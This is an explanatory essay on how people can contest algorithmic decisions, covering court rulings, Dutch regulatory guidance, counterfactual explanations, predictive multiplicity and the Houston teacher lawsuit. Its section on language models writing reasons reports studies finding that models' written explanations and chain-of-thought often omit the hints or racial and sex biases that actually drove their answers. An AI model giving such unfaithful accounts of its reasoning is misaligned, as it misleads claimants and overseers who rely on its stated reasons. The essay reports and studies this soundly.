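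The list also does not show that refusing Alice was right. A loan officer who wrote "I refused her because of the cereal she buys" might be truthfully reporting the cause of his decision, but he would not have given a good reason for it. The refusal may still be correct if Alice already owes far more than she can repay, even though her debts played no part in it. To find out, a reviewer would need to know her income and debts, which are not on the list.

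### What courts and regulators require

France restricts which software public authorities may use to make decisions alone. In 2018 a group of senators asked the Constitutional Council, which can examine bills before they become law, to review a data protection bill that let public authorities make some individual decisions by algorithm alone. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC* (2018) accepted this on several conditions. The authority must control the algorithm and any changes to it well enough to explain to the affected person, in detail and intelligibly, how it was applied to her. The authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval. If the person asks the authority to reconsider, it may not rely solely on the algorithm again.

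The ban on self-revising algorithms clearly covers a system that retrains itself every night on the day's claims. It less clearly covers a model that the office trained once and then froze, since that model's rule doesn't change during use. The duty to explain is a greater obstacle for a frozen model. If nobody in the housing office can explain intelligibly how the model handled a claim, the office can't meet the Council's condition, however rarely it retrains the model.

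The EU's Court of Justice has focused on what the affected person receives. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. An Austrian court found that the agency had not given her the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that the GDPR requires, as SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025) reports. The dispute over what the agency then had to disclose reached the Court of Justice as *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*.

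The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The agency has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. It can't do this by sending her a formula or a description of every step in the calculation, because neither is concise and comprehensible. Telling her how different data would have changed the result may be enough. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* adds that an agency can't use trade secrets to keep the information from a regulator or court, which must weigh the competing interests.

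This improves on an outline of a method and a bare score. But the Court's test has two parts, and an agency can satisfy the first without the second. The customer might understand that her address lowered her score and still not know what she would have to prove to win. The judgment requires the agency to explain how it reached its result, but that explanation may not give her an argument that the result was wrong.

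American law leaves larger gaps in its rules for private lenders. Pasquale finds that the Fair Credit Reporting Act does not require lenders to disclose the data behind many kinds of algorithmic lending, and that guidance on the notices they must send to applicants they refuse is still underdeveloped.

The most detailed requirements are in draft guidance that the Dutch data protection authority published on 21 April 2026, summarised in Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026). Operators would give everyone a general explanation, usually before the decision. Anyone who asked would also get a specific explanation, with the data used about her, the weight of each factor, any intermediate scores or categories, and the connection between her data and the result. The authority also wants explanations to be in plain language. Its example of a bad explanation,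 quoted by PPC Land, is that an applicant scored high on "FEAT_1_V.0.1". The better version is that the size of the loan she asked for mattered most.

The draft sorts models by how easily people can explain them. One of its examples of an easy model predicts the price of a house in Groningen as 100,000 euros plus 5,000 for each square metre. Larger models may need tools such as SHAP, but the authority cites a study that found that none of these tools yet explains a decision completely enough for the person to check it. For the most opaque models, the authority thinks no existing technique is sufficient for automated decisions.

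An article on Mondaq reads the draft as suggesting that compliant automated decisions may be what it calls "practically impossible" with an opaque language model. According to PPC Land, the draft requires an operator to establish, before using an opaque model, whether it will be able to explain the decisions. Digital Policy Alert's *Netherlands* (2026) similarly concludes that such operators are unlikely to succeed. However, the guidance concerns decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so it would not stop an official from using a language model to help her decide. It is also still a draft. The consultation closed on 26 May, and the authority promised, when announcing a workshop at the CPDP conference, to publish the guidance later in the year.

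The commentators on Mondaq also think that operators can do more than the "black box" label suggests. Even if a business cannot predict or reconstruct an output, it can describe the data, its policies, the model version, how it tested the model, and the opportunities for human review. This advice is sensible, but most of these items support the use of the model in general. Alice would learn that the lender had tested its system carefully, but not why it refused her.

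### When a language model writes the reasons

A language model can write a refusal letter that sets out facts, a rule and a conclusion, as a conscientious official would. The Dutch draft rejects such a letter as an explanation of how the model reached its answer. It gives the example of a model that answers 3 when asked for the square root of 9, then explains that 3 times 3 is 9. This is a good argument for the answer, but it contains no information about what happened inside the model.

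Researchers at the AI company Anthropic have directly observed the same gap between the explanation a system gives and how it reached its answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced the internal steps the model Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. One set of steps estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the results. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

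Some newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning could in principle be the process that produces the answer. Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular option, and checked whether models that switched to the hinted answer mentioned the hint in their written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so a claimant should not assume that a long decision letter is a candid one.

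Arcuschin, Janiak, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2025) looked for the problem without planting hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, they asked models pairs of questions, such as whether one place is further south than another and then whether the second is further south than the first. Models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. This does not contradict the 25% figure for the same model, because reversing the question detects only hidden influences that lead to a contradiction.

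There is also evidence that written reasoning is more informative on harder problems. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, the research organisation METR (2025) used clues that a model could exploit only by working through several steps, and found that the written reasoning then usually revealed what the model was doing. But the influences that a benefit claimant would most want to know about can be simple, such as a foreign surname, which a model can react to without several steps of reasoning.

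In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models choose job applicants for interview, and changed details that indicated the applicant's race or sex. In realistic settings, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, with the models favouring Black and female applicants. The models' written reasoning gave no sign of this bias, so a rejected applicant who read it would have found only remarks about qualifications and experience.

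Companies have since replaced most of the models in these experiments, so the percentages do not apply to current ones. But the experiments show that a plausible letter is weak evidence of what produced the decision. An office may also use one system to score the claim and another to write the letter, which makes the letter even weaker evidence. The letter-writing model has only the information about the scoring model that the office passes on, perhaps the score and a feature-importance list, and fills in the rest with whatever sounds sensible.

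### Officials rationalise too

People are often wrong about the causes of their own choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the experimenters asked whether it could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

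A housing official who thinks he refused a claim because of a bank account may have been reacting to the claimant's accent. Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and colleagues (2019) therefore ask, in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, whether people hold software to a double standard. They argue that people who call for transparent algorithms often expect more transparency than a human decider could provide. Huang and Grote describe a related worry, that a right to explanation would demand more transparency than public policy or even good scientific practice provides.

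The objection is right that a stated reason may not be what caused the decision, but appeals have never depended on officials knowing their own minds. In *Ermakov*, the council officer gave sworn evidence that his real reasons differed from those in the decision letter, and the court still held the council to the letter. A stated reason is useful in an appeal whether or not it caused the decision, because the claimant can attack it, the reviewer can compare it with the file and the law, and the authority can be held to it in the next case.

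That last effect is much harder to get from a learned system. An official who has written that a shared account shows a partnership will probably remember it, and his colleagues may remind him if he forgets. A letter written by a language model has no effect on the scoring model, which may approve a claimant with the same kind of account the next morning. So the office has to make the commitment. Suppose it has sent 200 letters that give a shared account as the sole ground for refusal. It could search its approved claims for people who have a shared account and the same household arrangements as those it refused. If it finds 150 of them, it has not been applying the ground it gave, and it must either reopen the refusals or explain what distinguishes them. The office can make this check without knowing how the model works.

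The check could also show that no sentence of ordinary length describes what the model does. If the model responds to hundreds of small correlations, the office may find exceptions to every reason it tries. An official's decisions are inconsistent too, and may be no better, but an office can overrule his reason or adopt it as policy, and expect him to comply from then on. It can make a learned system comply only by changing the system or applying a separate rule to its output.

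There is still a case for asking operators about causes. A biased official affects only the claims he handles, while a model with the same bias may affect every claim in the country. The bias could be present even if the reasons in each letter were respectable, as in the hiring experiment, so a claimant can't be expected to find it from her own letter. Huang and Grote assume that the person who contests a decision has to detect the error, whereas *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) argues that the operator should have to show that the decision was fair. The second position is more persuasive for hidden causes, because only the operator has records of all the decisions.

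### Adopting the reasons as one's own

If a reason binds whoever gives it, perhaps the operator can let a language model draft the letter and then adopt the draft. Officials already sign letters that their assistants wrote, and the letters are still considered valid. *Potentials and challenges of large language models*, a law article on administrative decisions, accepts that an authority can sometimes meet its duty to give reasons with text from a language model, but stresses that officials must be able to oversee the system effectively.

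A language model can usually argue for either result. From the same file, it could write one letter explaining why the man is a partner and another explaining why he is a lodger, and both might read well. If the official sees only the letter that matches the score, she will probably find it convincing. She really adopts the reasons only if she has checked the facts against the file, has asked whether they satisfy the rule, and would have granted the claim if they had not satisfied it. She also has to do this before the refusal goes out. If she only thinks about the reasons once the claimant appeals, she is in the same position as the Commission's lawyers in *Chenery*.

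Reviewing each refusal properly costs more than just signing it. The clerk in the earlier example confirmed 1,000 refusals at a cost of 1,000. An official on the same pay who spends twenty minutes on each instead of two costs 10,000. If she catches 40 of the 100 wrong refusals, the office pays 250 for each one she prevents. An office that saves money on wrong refusals will tend to prefer just signing them unless a court or regulator examines how the refusal letters were produced.

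Metro's *Privacywaakhond waarschuwt* (2026) reports that the Dutch data protection authority examined 29 debt collection firms and found some using algorithms, and information from social media, to estimate whether people would pay. Some of the firms' decisions appeared to be fully automated. Katja Mur, an authority board member, wants there to be an employee "of flesh and blood" who can answer for the decision. The collectors' trade association agrees that a person should assess any decision with serious consequences, but says it can't yet judge whether the 29 firms are typical of its members.

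An official who has to answer for a refusal will sometimes find nothing in the file against the claimant except her score. A high score can be a good reason to investigate, for example by asking to see the lodger's tenancy agreement. But the housing scheme allows the office to count a partner's income, and a high score doesn't establish that the lodger is the claimant's partner. If the investigation finds nothing either, the official has no ground for refusal to put in the letter and should pay the claim.

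## Evidence that can overturn a model's decision

If software refuses someone, she may get no reasons she can dispute, but she can still try to prove that the decision was wrong. What she has to prove depends on what "wrong" means. If a bank refuses her a loan, "wrong" could mean that she would have repaid it or that her chance of repaying was higher than the bank's model estimated, and evidence of one isn't always evidence of the other.

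### Three decisions about one loan

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) separates these meanings for decisions that depend on a fact nobody can observe at the time, such as whether an applicant will repay or whether a student cheated. Suppose a bank wants to lend to people who will repay, and approves anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is above 0.80. Its model estimates Ruth's chance at 0.78, so the bank refuses her.

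Let the true outcome y be 1 if Ruth would repay and 0 if she wouldn't. Her true details are x, and the details in the bank's file are x̃. The true probability that someone with details x repays is p(x), the model's estimate is p̂, and the threshold is τ. A decision of 1 means approval.

| Decision | Definition | In Ruth's case |
|---|---|---|
| Normatively correct | d* = y | Approve if she would repay |
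| Epistemically correct | d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ | Approve if more than 80% of people with her true details repay |
| Actual | d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ | Refuse, because 0.78 is below 0.80 |

Whether a refusal is epistemically correct doesn't depend on whether the applicant would actually have repaid. If 83% of people with Ruth's details repay, refusing her a loan is epistemically incorrect, although she may be one of the 17% who would default. If only 75% repay, the refusal is epistemically correct even if she would have repaid in full.

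Under these definitions, applicants can hold the bank only to its own aims and threshold, so an applicant who thinks that 0.80 is too strict needs a different argument. Freiesleben and colleagues defend this restriction by arguing that the parties settle most disputes by negotiation, where a bank will find it hard to reject an argument based on its own principles. This defense assumes that the bank sincerely wants to lend to everyone who would repay. The operator in the earlier housing example profited from wrong refusals, and Freiesleben and colleagues leave such adversarial cases as an open problem.

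An applicant might establish any of four things, which the paper ranks from the strongest ground for reversal to the weakest:

- the decision misjudged the true outcome (normative contestability);
- it misjudged what her details warrant (epistemic contestability);
- the model decides wrongly about someone with similar details (somewhere contestability);
- the model's probability estimate is off for someone with similar details (somewhere inaccuracy).

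Only the top two justify changing the decision about Ruth. Nearly every model makes some mistakes, so a mistake about someone like Ruth is weak evidence that the model was wrong about her.

### What an explanation can prove

Many writers on explainable AI expect that people can use common sense to object when an explanation shows the model doing something absurd. Freiesleben and colleagues test this idea on three common kinds of explanation and conclude that none of them reaches the top two levels.

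A counterfactual explanation names a small change to a person's data that would have changed the decision. Using public data on German borrowers, researchers found an applicant whom their model refused a loan of 1,344 but would have approved for 1,382. If two almost identical applications deserve the same answer, the model got one of them wrong. But the mistake could be the approval, in which case the applicant has shown only that the bank should refuse both loans.

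A simplified version of one of their examples shows how this happens. Suppose the only data is a number x between 0 and 1, the true chance of repaying equals x, and the threshold for a loan is 0.50. The model wrongly estimates the chance as 2x when x is below 0.50 and as 2 − 2x when x is above it. An applicant at 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40 and is refused, while another at 0.26 gets 0.52 and receives a loan. The first applicant can truthfully complain that the model treated two similar people differently, but both true chances are below 0.50, so her refusal was correct.

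LIME, another kind of explanation, runs the model on many slightly altered copies of a person's data and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Each weight shows which way an item pushed the score. For the German applicant, LIME gave the size of the loan a positive weight, although most people would expect a bigger loan to be harder to repay. A weight in the wrong direction can show that some nearby estimates are wrong, but not that any of them is on the wrong side of the threshold. In the simplified example, the model gives 0.90 to someone whose true chance of repaying is 0.55 and only 0.80 to someone whose true chance is 0.60. It ranks them in the wrong order but still correctly gives both a loan.

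The third method, Anchors, looks for a short rule that nearly always determines the model's decision for similar people. In the German data, one such rule combined a particular current account status with a loan term of more than 31 months, and the model refused all 83 people in the training data who met both conditions. An applicant might object that her savings are a good enough reason to approve a long loan. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that this conflict, too, shows only that the model made an error in some case similar to hers, not necessarily in her own.

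The argument is weaker for Anchors than for the other two. If good savings were sufficient for approval, and the applicant had them, then refusing her would be wrong. The example meant to show otherwise has a person at 0.55 and an intuitive rule that covers only people below 0.50, so the rule doesn't apply to that person. In practice the conclusion mostly holds, because people seldom know a condition that is sufficient whatever else is true. Even large savings, for example, can be outweighed by large debts.

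The German example also came from a decision tree that the researchers had let grow without limit, so it overfitted its data. It classified 68% of test applicants correctly, while approving everyone would have been correct for 70%. An absurd counterfactual may therefore be a good reason to stop using a model, even if it doesn't entitle the applicant to a loan.

It may also be enough to get her a new decision. In *Chenery*, the Supreme Court set aside the Commission's order because the ground given for it was bad, without deciding that the result was wrong. A tribunal could similarly reject a model that favours larger loans for no apparent reason and tell the bank to decide again. The three methods do badly on the paper's test because it requires them to show whether the applicant should have won, and many reviewers don't need to know that.

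### Choosing one's own questions

Huang and Grote distinguish evidence good enough to trigger a review from evidence good enough to overturn the decision, and they define contestability by the first, lower standard. How useful a counterfactual is by that standard depends on what went wrong.

Employers rejected Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, for low-skill service jobs after he took a personality test. It would have helped him to know that a better test result would have got him an interview, but he would still have had to show that his illness lowered his result and had little bearing on the work. An applicant who learns that he would have got an interview had he been white may need nothing more, because a counterfactual can directly prove the wrong when the wrong is the use of the characteristic itself. This doesn't contradict Freiesleben and colleagues, who deliberately leave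 discrimination aside.

Other mistakes are harder to find with a counterfactual. In an invented example, a hospital's model predicts that a vegan called Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and would not have done so if he ate meat. The model has presumably learned that vegans often lack iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron, so the pattern probably doesn't hold for him. The counterfactual helps him only because he knows about his condition and understands why it matters. In another example, a bank refuses a mortgage because it has recorded the wrong ratio of debt to income. A counterfactual would reveal this only if it mentioned that ratio. Showing the applicant her file would be simpler.

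A decision usually has many true counterfactuals, and an operator can choose to disclose a harmless one. It could tell Behm that he would have got the job with a doctorate. Disclosing every relevant one soon becomes impractical. A model might reject someone who would have succeeded as a white man but not as a white woman or a Black man, so someone has to test combinations as well as single characteristics. With one alternative value for each characteristic, three characteristics give 7 combinations and ten give 1,023.

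Huang and Grote therefore propose that the affected person choose the changes and test them on the model herself. They would limit the number of tests, because unlimited answers could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. They also want a case worker to help her choose, since she may not know which facts about her life matter to the decision. This would cost far more than sending everyone an automatic counterfactual, and they leave open how much cost is reasonable.

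Some suspicions of bias take very few queries to test. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) scores an application, then changes race, sex and age, or close substitutes for them, to the values of the advantaged group and scores it again. If the decision changes, those characteristics made the difference. The method misses any substitute that nobody thought to include, such as a hobby that mostly men list, and Barach tested it on census incomes and criminal risk scores rather than real hiring decisions. It still gives an applicant a concrete result that a rejection letter is unlikely to provide.

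### Correcting the file

Wrong data is the simplest of the three grounds that Freiesleben and colleagues accept as sufficient to overturn a decision. Suppose the bank's file says that Ruth defaulted on a credit card, but the default belongs to someone else with the same name. The bank removes the default from her file and reruns the model, which now gives her a score of 0.84, so she should get the loan.

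An error in the data is Ruth's strongest ground for appeal because the bank can hardly dispute the model's result once the error is corrected. The bank relied on the model to refuse her, so rejecting the new result would cast doubt on the refusal too. Ruth must see the data, prove the correct value, and have someone rerun the decision, but she doesn't need to understand the model or show that it works well.

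The correction must also raise the score enough to change the decision. If removing the default raised Ruth's score only to 0.79, the bank would still refuse her under its rule. To find out whether the correction is enough, she needs what the paper calls what-if access, which lets her run the model on a limited set of other values. A dishonest applicant could use this access to search for values that produce an approval and then claim they are true. To guard against this, the bank can answer queries freely but ask for a bank statement or payslip before it changes the file.

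### Evidence the model never had

Suppose Ruth has nothing to correct, but she has signed a contract for a better-paid job starting next month, and the model has no input for future jobs. The score of 0.78 may be right for the information the model uses, but the bank now has more information. Freiesleben and colleagues call this overruling evidence if it would move the probability across the threshold. Because nobody can observe today whether Ruth will repay, such evidence is the closest most people can come to showing that a decision misjudged the true outcome.

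When a score is close to the threshold, fairly weak evidence can be enough. Ruth's probability of 0.78 is equivalent to odds of about 3.55 to 1, and the bank requires odds above 4 to 1. The contract is enough if, among people with her recorded details, those who would repay are more than 1.13 times (4/3.55) as likely to have one as those who would default. If they are twice as likely, her odds rise to about 7.1 to 1 and her probability to 0.88. An applicant with a score of 0.50 would need evidence more than four times as common among people who repay as among those who default.

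But nobody has measured these ratios. The model could not judge the contract, so a person has to estimate how much it should count, and two loan officers could reasonably disagree. Such evidence is strongest when it settles the question without an estimate. For example, if the housing office has treated a lodger as the claimant's partner, proof that he is the claimant's brother should be decisive. Proof that he is married to someone else and lives with her at weekends would only suggest that the office was wrong.

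Freiesleben and colleagues support this ground with a theorem that decisions made on more evidence produce no more errors on average, provided the probabilities are right. The proof counts every error equally, and in that form it holds only for a threshold of 0.50. Suppose 100 applicants each have a 0.81 chance of repaying. A bank with Ruth's threshold approves them all and makes 19 mistakes on average. New evidence divides them into 50 people at 0.79 and 50 at 0.83. The bank now refuses the first 50, of whom 39.5 on average would have repaid. It approves the other 50, of whom 8.5 on average default, so its average number of mistakes rises to 48.

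The bank is nevertheless better off. A threshold of 0.80 makes sense if a default costs four times as much as turning away a good borrower. With those mistakes counted as 4 and 1, the bank's losses fall from 76 to 73.5. More evidence therefore still improves the bank's decisions as measured by the cost of its mistakes, though not by the number of people it misjudges.

Appeals also bring in evidence selectively. Ruth will mention her new job, while an approved applicant who is about to lose hers will keep quiet. A reviewer can partly allow for this by asking Ruth about her debts and outgoings as well. The reviewer shouldn't dismiss the contract just because Ruth had a reason to produce it.

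### Equally good models that disagree

The remaining ground is predictive multiplicity, which *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) defines as the ability of a prediction problem to admit competing models with conflicting predictions. Training a model involves many choices, some of them arbitrary, such as the random numbers that start the process. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but wrong about different people. Researchers call a collection of such models a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same crime.

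Suppose the bank trains 100 models by the same procedure, and 40 of them would approve Ruth. If her details warrant approval, 60% of the models are wrong about her, and if her details warrant refusal, 40% are wrong. Either way, a model drawn at random from this procedure has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, if an applicant's data are correct, the chance of an error is at least the smaller of the share of models that approve and the share that refuse.

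The theorem alone can't establish that a refusal was more likely wrong than right, because the smaller share can't exceed 50%. It also gives the same guarantee whether the smaller group approved or refused. If 95 of the 100 models approved Ruth, the guaranteed chance of an error would fall to 5%, although the bank's refusal would look much worse. This happens because the theorem describes a model picked at random before anyone knows its decision. To use the 95 approvals as evidence that the refusal was probably wrong, Ruth must also argue that most of the models are usually right about people like her. That is plausible, but the models all learned from the same old loans and may share the same mistakes.

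The share of approvals also doesn't show how far apart the models' scores are. If the rival scores all lie between 0.77 and 0.82, Ruth is a borderline applicant, and any threshold will separate people who are nearly alike. If they range from 0.35 to 0.95, the models have learned little about people like her, and the bank should find out more before it decides. Conversely, models can agree on a decision while their scores differ widely. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives a case in which one model puts the risk at 9.3% and a rival puts it at 40.0%, although both reach the same yes-or-no answer. An applicant told only that the models agreed would not know how much their risk estimates differed.

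Whoever chooses the rival models can largely determine the result. One common definition counts every model whose error rate is within some tolerance of the bank model's. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) notes that the right tolerance depends on the application. If the tolerance is half a percentage point, perhaps 5% of the rivals approve Ruth. If it is two points, 35% might, so Ruth will prefer the wider tolerance and the bank the narrower one.

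Freiesleben and colleagues would instead draw the models at random from the procedure that produced the bank's model, without looking at Ruth's data. This stops either side from picking models that favor it. But the bank designed the procedure, and if only the random starting numbers can vary, the rival models may hardly differ. A regulator or an outside expert should therefore set the range of reasonable design choices before any appeal begins.

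Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, show that rough methods can be good enough. They suggest retraining the model with different settings or variations of the data and reporting how much the results conflict for each person. They argue that the EU's AI Act already supports this kind of reporting, because it calls for providers of high-risk systems to report accuracy for specific persons as well as overall. Under their proposal, however, the information goes to the organisation using the system, so Ruth would see it only if the bank passed it on.

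### Should disagreement favour the applicant?

In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) propose that when similarly accurate models disagree about a prisoner, the prisoner should get the lowest risk that any of them assigns. They studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate how likely a prisoner is to reoffend, and built alternative models from about 17,500 releases. Similarly accurate models agreed about individual prisoners considerably more often than in the theoretical worst case.

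The policy is easy to explain, and nobody can complain that an equally good model would have treated them better. But it becomes more generous as the number of models grows. Someone whom 5% of possible models favour has about a 40% chance of finding a favourable one among ten, and more than a 99% chance among a hundred. The policy also shifts mistakes onto other people. An outside audit had already criticised RisCanvi for missing many prisoners who went on to reoffend, and choosing the lowest score from a set of models will miss at least as many of them as using any one of those models alone.

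A bank can calculate the cost more easily. Suppose it approves everyone whom at least one rival model would approve, which adds 60 borrowers who repay and 20 who default. If a default costs four times what a good loan earns, the 20 defaults cost as much as 80 good loans earn, so the bank loses money on the added borrowers. A private lender could reasonably decline to do this for applicants who have no right to a loan.

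The housing office does not need such a policy, because a score alone does not establish that a lodger is the claimant's partner, even if other models give the same result.

*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) cites Creel and Hellman's argument that an isolated arbitrary decision isn't inherently a moral problem unless the person has some other right that makes it one. The paper is about medicine, but its recommendation to send unstable cases to human review would suit Ruth's case too. Forty approvals out of 100 are a good reason for a person to look at her application and ask for more evidence, but not to grant the loan without that review.

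Ruth can rely on more than one ground, although the assumptions behind them are in tension. When she corrects her file, she assumes that the bank's model is right, and when she points to rival models, she assumes that it is no better than they are. Lawyers often argue in the alternative like this. But if her corrected score were 0.81, the bank could answer that many of the rival models would still refuse her.

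### The Houston teachers

Between 2011 and 2015, the school district in Houston, Texas, judged its teachers partly by a statistical model that compared their pupils' progress on standardised tests with the state average. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores and kept its method secret, even from the district. In 2012 the district made low scores a ground for not renewing a teacher's contract, and set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. The teachers' union and several teachers sued in 2014.

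The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas describes how little teachers could do to check their scores. The district did not verify the scores and conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them either, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher would. A small error could change a teacher's category, since a score of −2.01 fell into a lower one than −1.99. Yet the district would not promptly correct a score even when it found a mistake. Each score depended on everyone else's, so correcting one would have meant paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which could have changed every other teacher's result.

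The judge relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers whom the government had dismissed after urine tests showed traces of cocaine. An appeals court overturned the dismissals because the samples no longer existed and the men could not have them tested independently. Being able to question the laboratory's director about his methods was not enough. The judge thought the teachers were in the same position, so he let their claim of unfair procedure go forward. He accepted that SAS could keep its trade secrets, but the district could not then use secret scores to dismiss people.

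The teachers lost their other claims, including that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational way of judging them. The judge held that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". The surviving claim concerned only whether SAS had applied its own method correctly to the right data. It therefore resembles Ruth's complaint about the wrong credit card default more than an argument that the model predicts badly.

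The case was settled before trial. According to AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the national teachers' union, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on these scores as long as the teachers could not independently test or challenge them. The local union's president said this ended these dismissals because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

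### Records for rerunning a decision

Ruth's evidence is of little use if the bank can't reconstruct what it did. Most operators update their models and overwrite old data, so by the time she appeals, the model that refused her may no longer exist. To answer her, the bank needs to have kept:

- the data it used about her, with the source and date of each item;
- the exact version of the model, including the code that prepares the data;
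- the threshold on that day, and any other rule it applied to the score;
- the score, the decision, and whatever a human reviewer added;
- a working way to run that version again, on the original data or on corrected data.

An operator that buys its model should require the supplier to preserve the version it used, because a version number isn't enough if the supplier has deleted that version. When a score depends on other people's data, as in Houston, the operator must also keep that data. If the system's answers vary from one run to the next, as a language model's often do, the operator must keep the original answer too. A reviewer can then run the same case 50 times and see how often the result changes.

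For an appeal based on multiplicity, the bank would also need its training data and procedure, or a set of rival models that it trained along with the original. Having the rival models already is better, because nobody could accuse the bank of choosing them after seeing who had appealed.

The bank should keep all these records for at least as long as someone can appeal, and longer if it can reopen old decisions itself. Michigan's agency accused people of fraud over claims that were up to six years old. Keeping so much personal data also creates a risk, which the bank can reduce by restricting who may open the records and deleting them when the retention period ends.

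A rerun on the original data should give 0.78 again. That would confirm only that the bank followed its procedure, and Ruth could still argue that her data were wrong or incomplete. But if the rerun gives 0.81, or the bank can't rerun the decision, the bank has no reliable evidence that its rule required a refusal. If the bank could uphold the refusal anyway, it would have a reason to keep poor records, so it should have to set the refusal aside and decide again on evidence that Ruth can check.

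## Choosing the reviewer and the standard of review

A claimant's evidence may convince the reviewer and the claimant may still lose, because the standard of review sets how wrong a decision must be before the reviewer changes it. Under fresh (de novo) review, the reviewer decides the case anew and gives the first decision no weight. Under deferential review, the reviewer leaves the decision alone unless it falls outside a tolerated range.

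### One error under two standards

Suppose an official refuses housing benefit because the claimant shares a bank account with the man at her address. The file also contains a tenancy agreement and photographs of two bedrooms, and a reviewer concludes that the man is probably a lodger. On fresh review, the reviewer awards the benefit. On deferential review, the reviewer asks only whether a reasonable official could have concluded that the man was the claimant's partner. A shared account is some evidence of that, so the reviewer upholds the refusal despite believing it is wrong.

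Rosenberg described an Ohio lawsuit in which two courts took these different approaches to the same order. After a head-on collision, the defendant offered evidence that the plaintiff had been driving without lights, and the jurors wrote on the verdict form that both drivers had been negligent. The trial judge thought only the defendant was at fault and ordered a new trial. An intermediate court disagreed and reinstated the verdict. The state's supreme court restored the trial judge's order because disagreement alone did not entitle the intermediate court to overturn a ruling within his discretion.

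American appeals courts choose the standard of review according to the kind of question. The law professor Martha Davis explains in *Standards of Review* (2000) that they decide questions of law afresh, but uphold a trial judge's findings of fact unless these are clearly erroneous, and discretionary rulings unless the judge abused that discretion. "Abuse of discretion" has no settled meaning. *Trial-Court Discretion* (Sneed, 2012) quotes three definitions from appeals courts. One requires a ruling that no reasonable person would have made. Another requires a firm conviction that the judge made a clear error of judgment. The loosest requires only that the appeals court think the judge made a mistake, which is hard to distinguish from fresh review.

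Sneed, a federal appeals judge, also went through two volumes of federal appeals decisions from around 1981. Of 427 cases, 123 seemed to involve review for abuse of discretion, and those contained 149 discretionary rulings. The appeals courts disapproved 42 of the rulings (28.2%) and approved the rest, so appellants had a real chance of winning despite the deference. But the losing parties had picked these rulings as worth appealing, and Sneed warned that there was "nothing scientific" about his list.

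### Whether the reasons for deference apply to a model

Rosenberg thought that judges often gave bad reasons for deferring, such as that appeals courts would never finish their work if they examined every ruling, or that constant second-guessing would demoralise trial judges. Both may be true, but they apply equally to every ruling, so they don't help a court decide which ones to leave alone. The argument about morale doesn't apply to a model, because it has no morale to protect. Its operator may well have too many appeals to handle, but that is a reason to hire reviewers or make fewer mistakes rather than to defer to the model.

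He accepted two other reasons. Some questions depend on circumstances too varied for anyone to write a rule, and the trial judge sees the trial firsthand. In one case, a railway worker called Barrett claimed that an accident had left him with a permanent twitch of the head, and a jury awarded him $12,500. The railway's investigators then filmed him going at least two hours without twitching. When Barrett learned that they were following him, the twitching started again and continued until the railway's deadline for requesting a new trial had passed. The railway asked the trial judge to set the award aside for fraud. He agreed that there were "some strange things" in the case but refused. The appeals court upheld his decision and said it would also have upheld the opposite ruling, because the trial judge, unlike the appeals judges, had seen Barrett twitch.

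Rosenberg's main reason for deferring to a trial judge is that the judge was there, and this doesn't apply to a model. All of a model's information about a claimant is in its input data, which the operator can store and hand over in full. Rosenberg criticised appeals courts for deferring when they had all the material that the trial judge had, and he expected video recordings of trials to weaken the case for deference further. A reviewer who meets the claimant has first-hand contact that the model lacks. A caseworker's presence at an interview may justify some deference to the caseworker's notes, but not to a score calculated from them.

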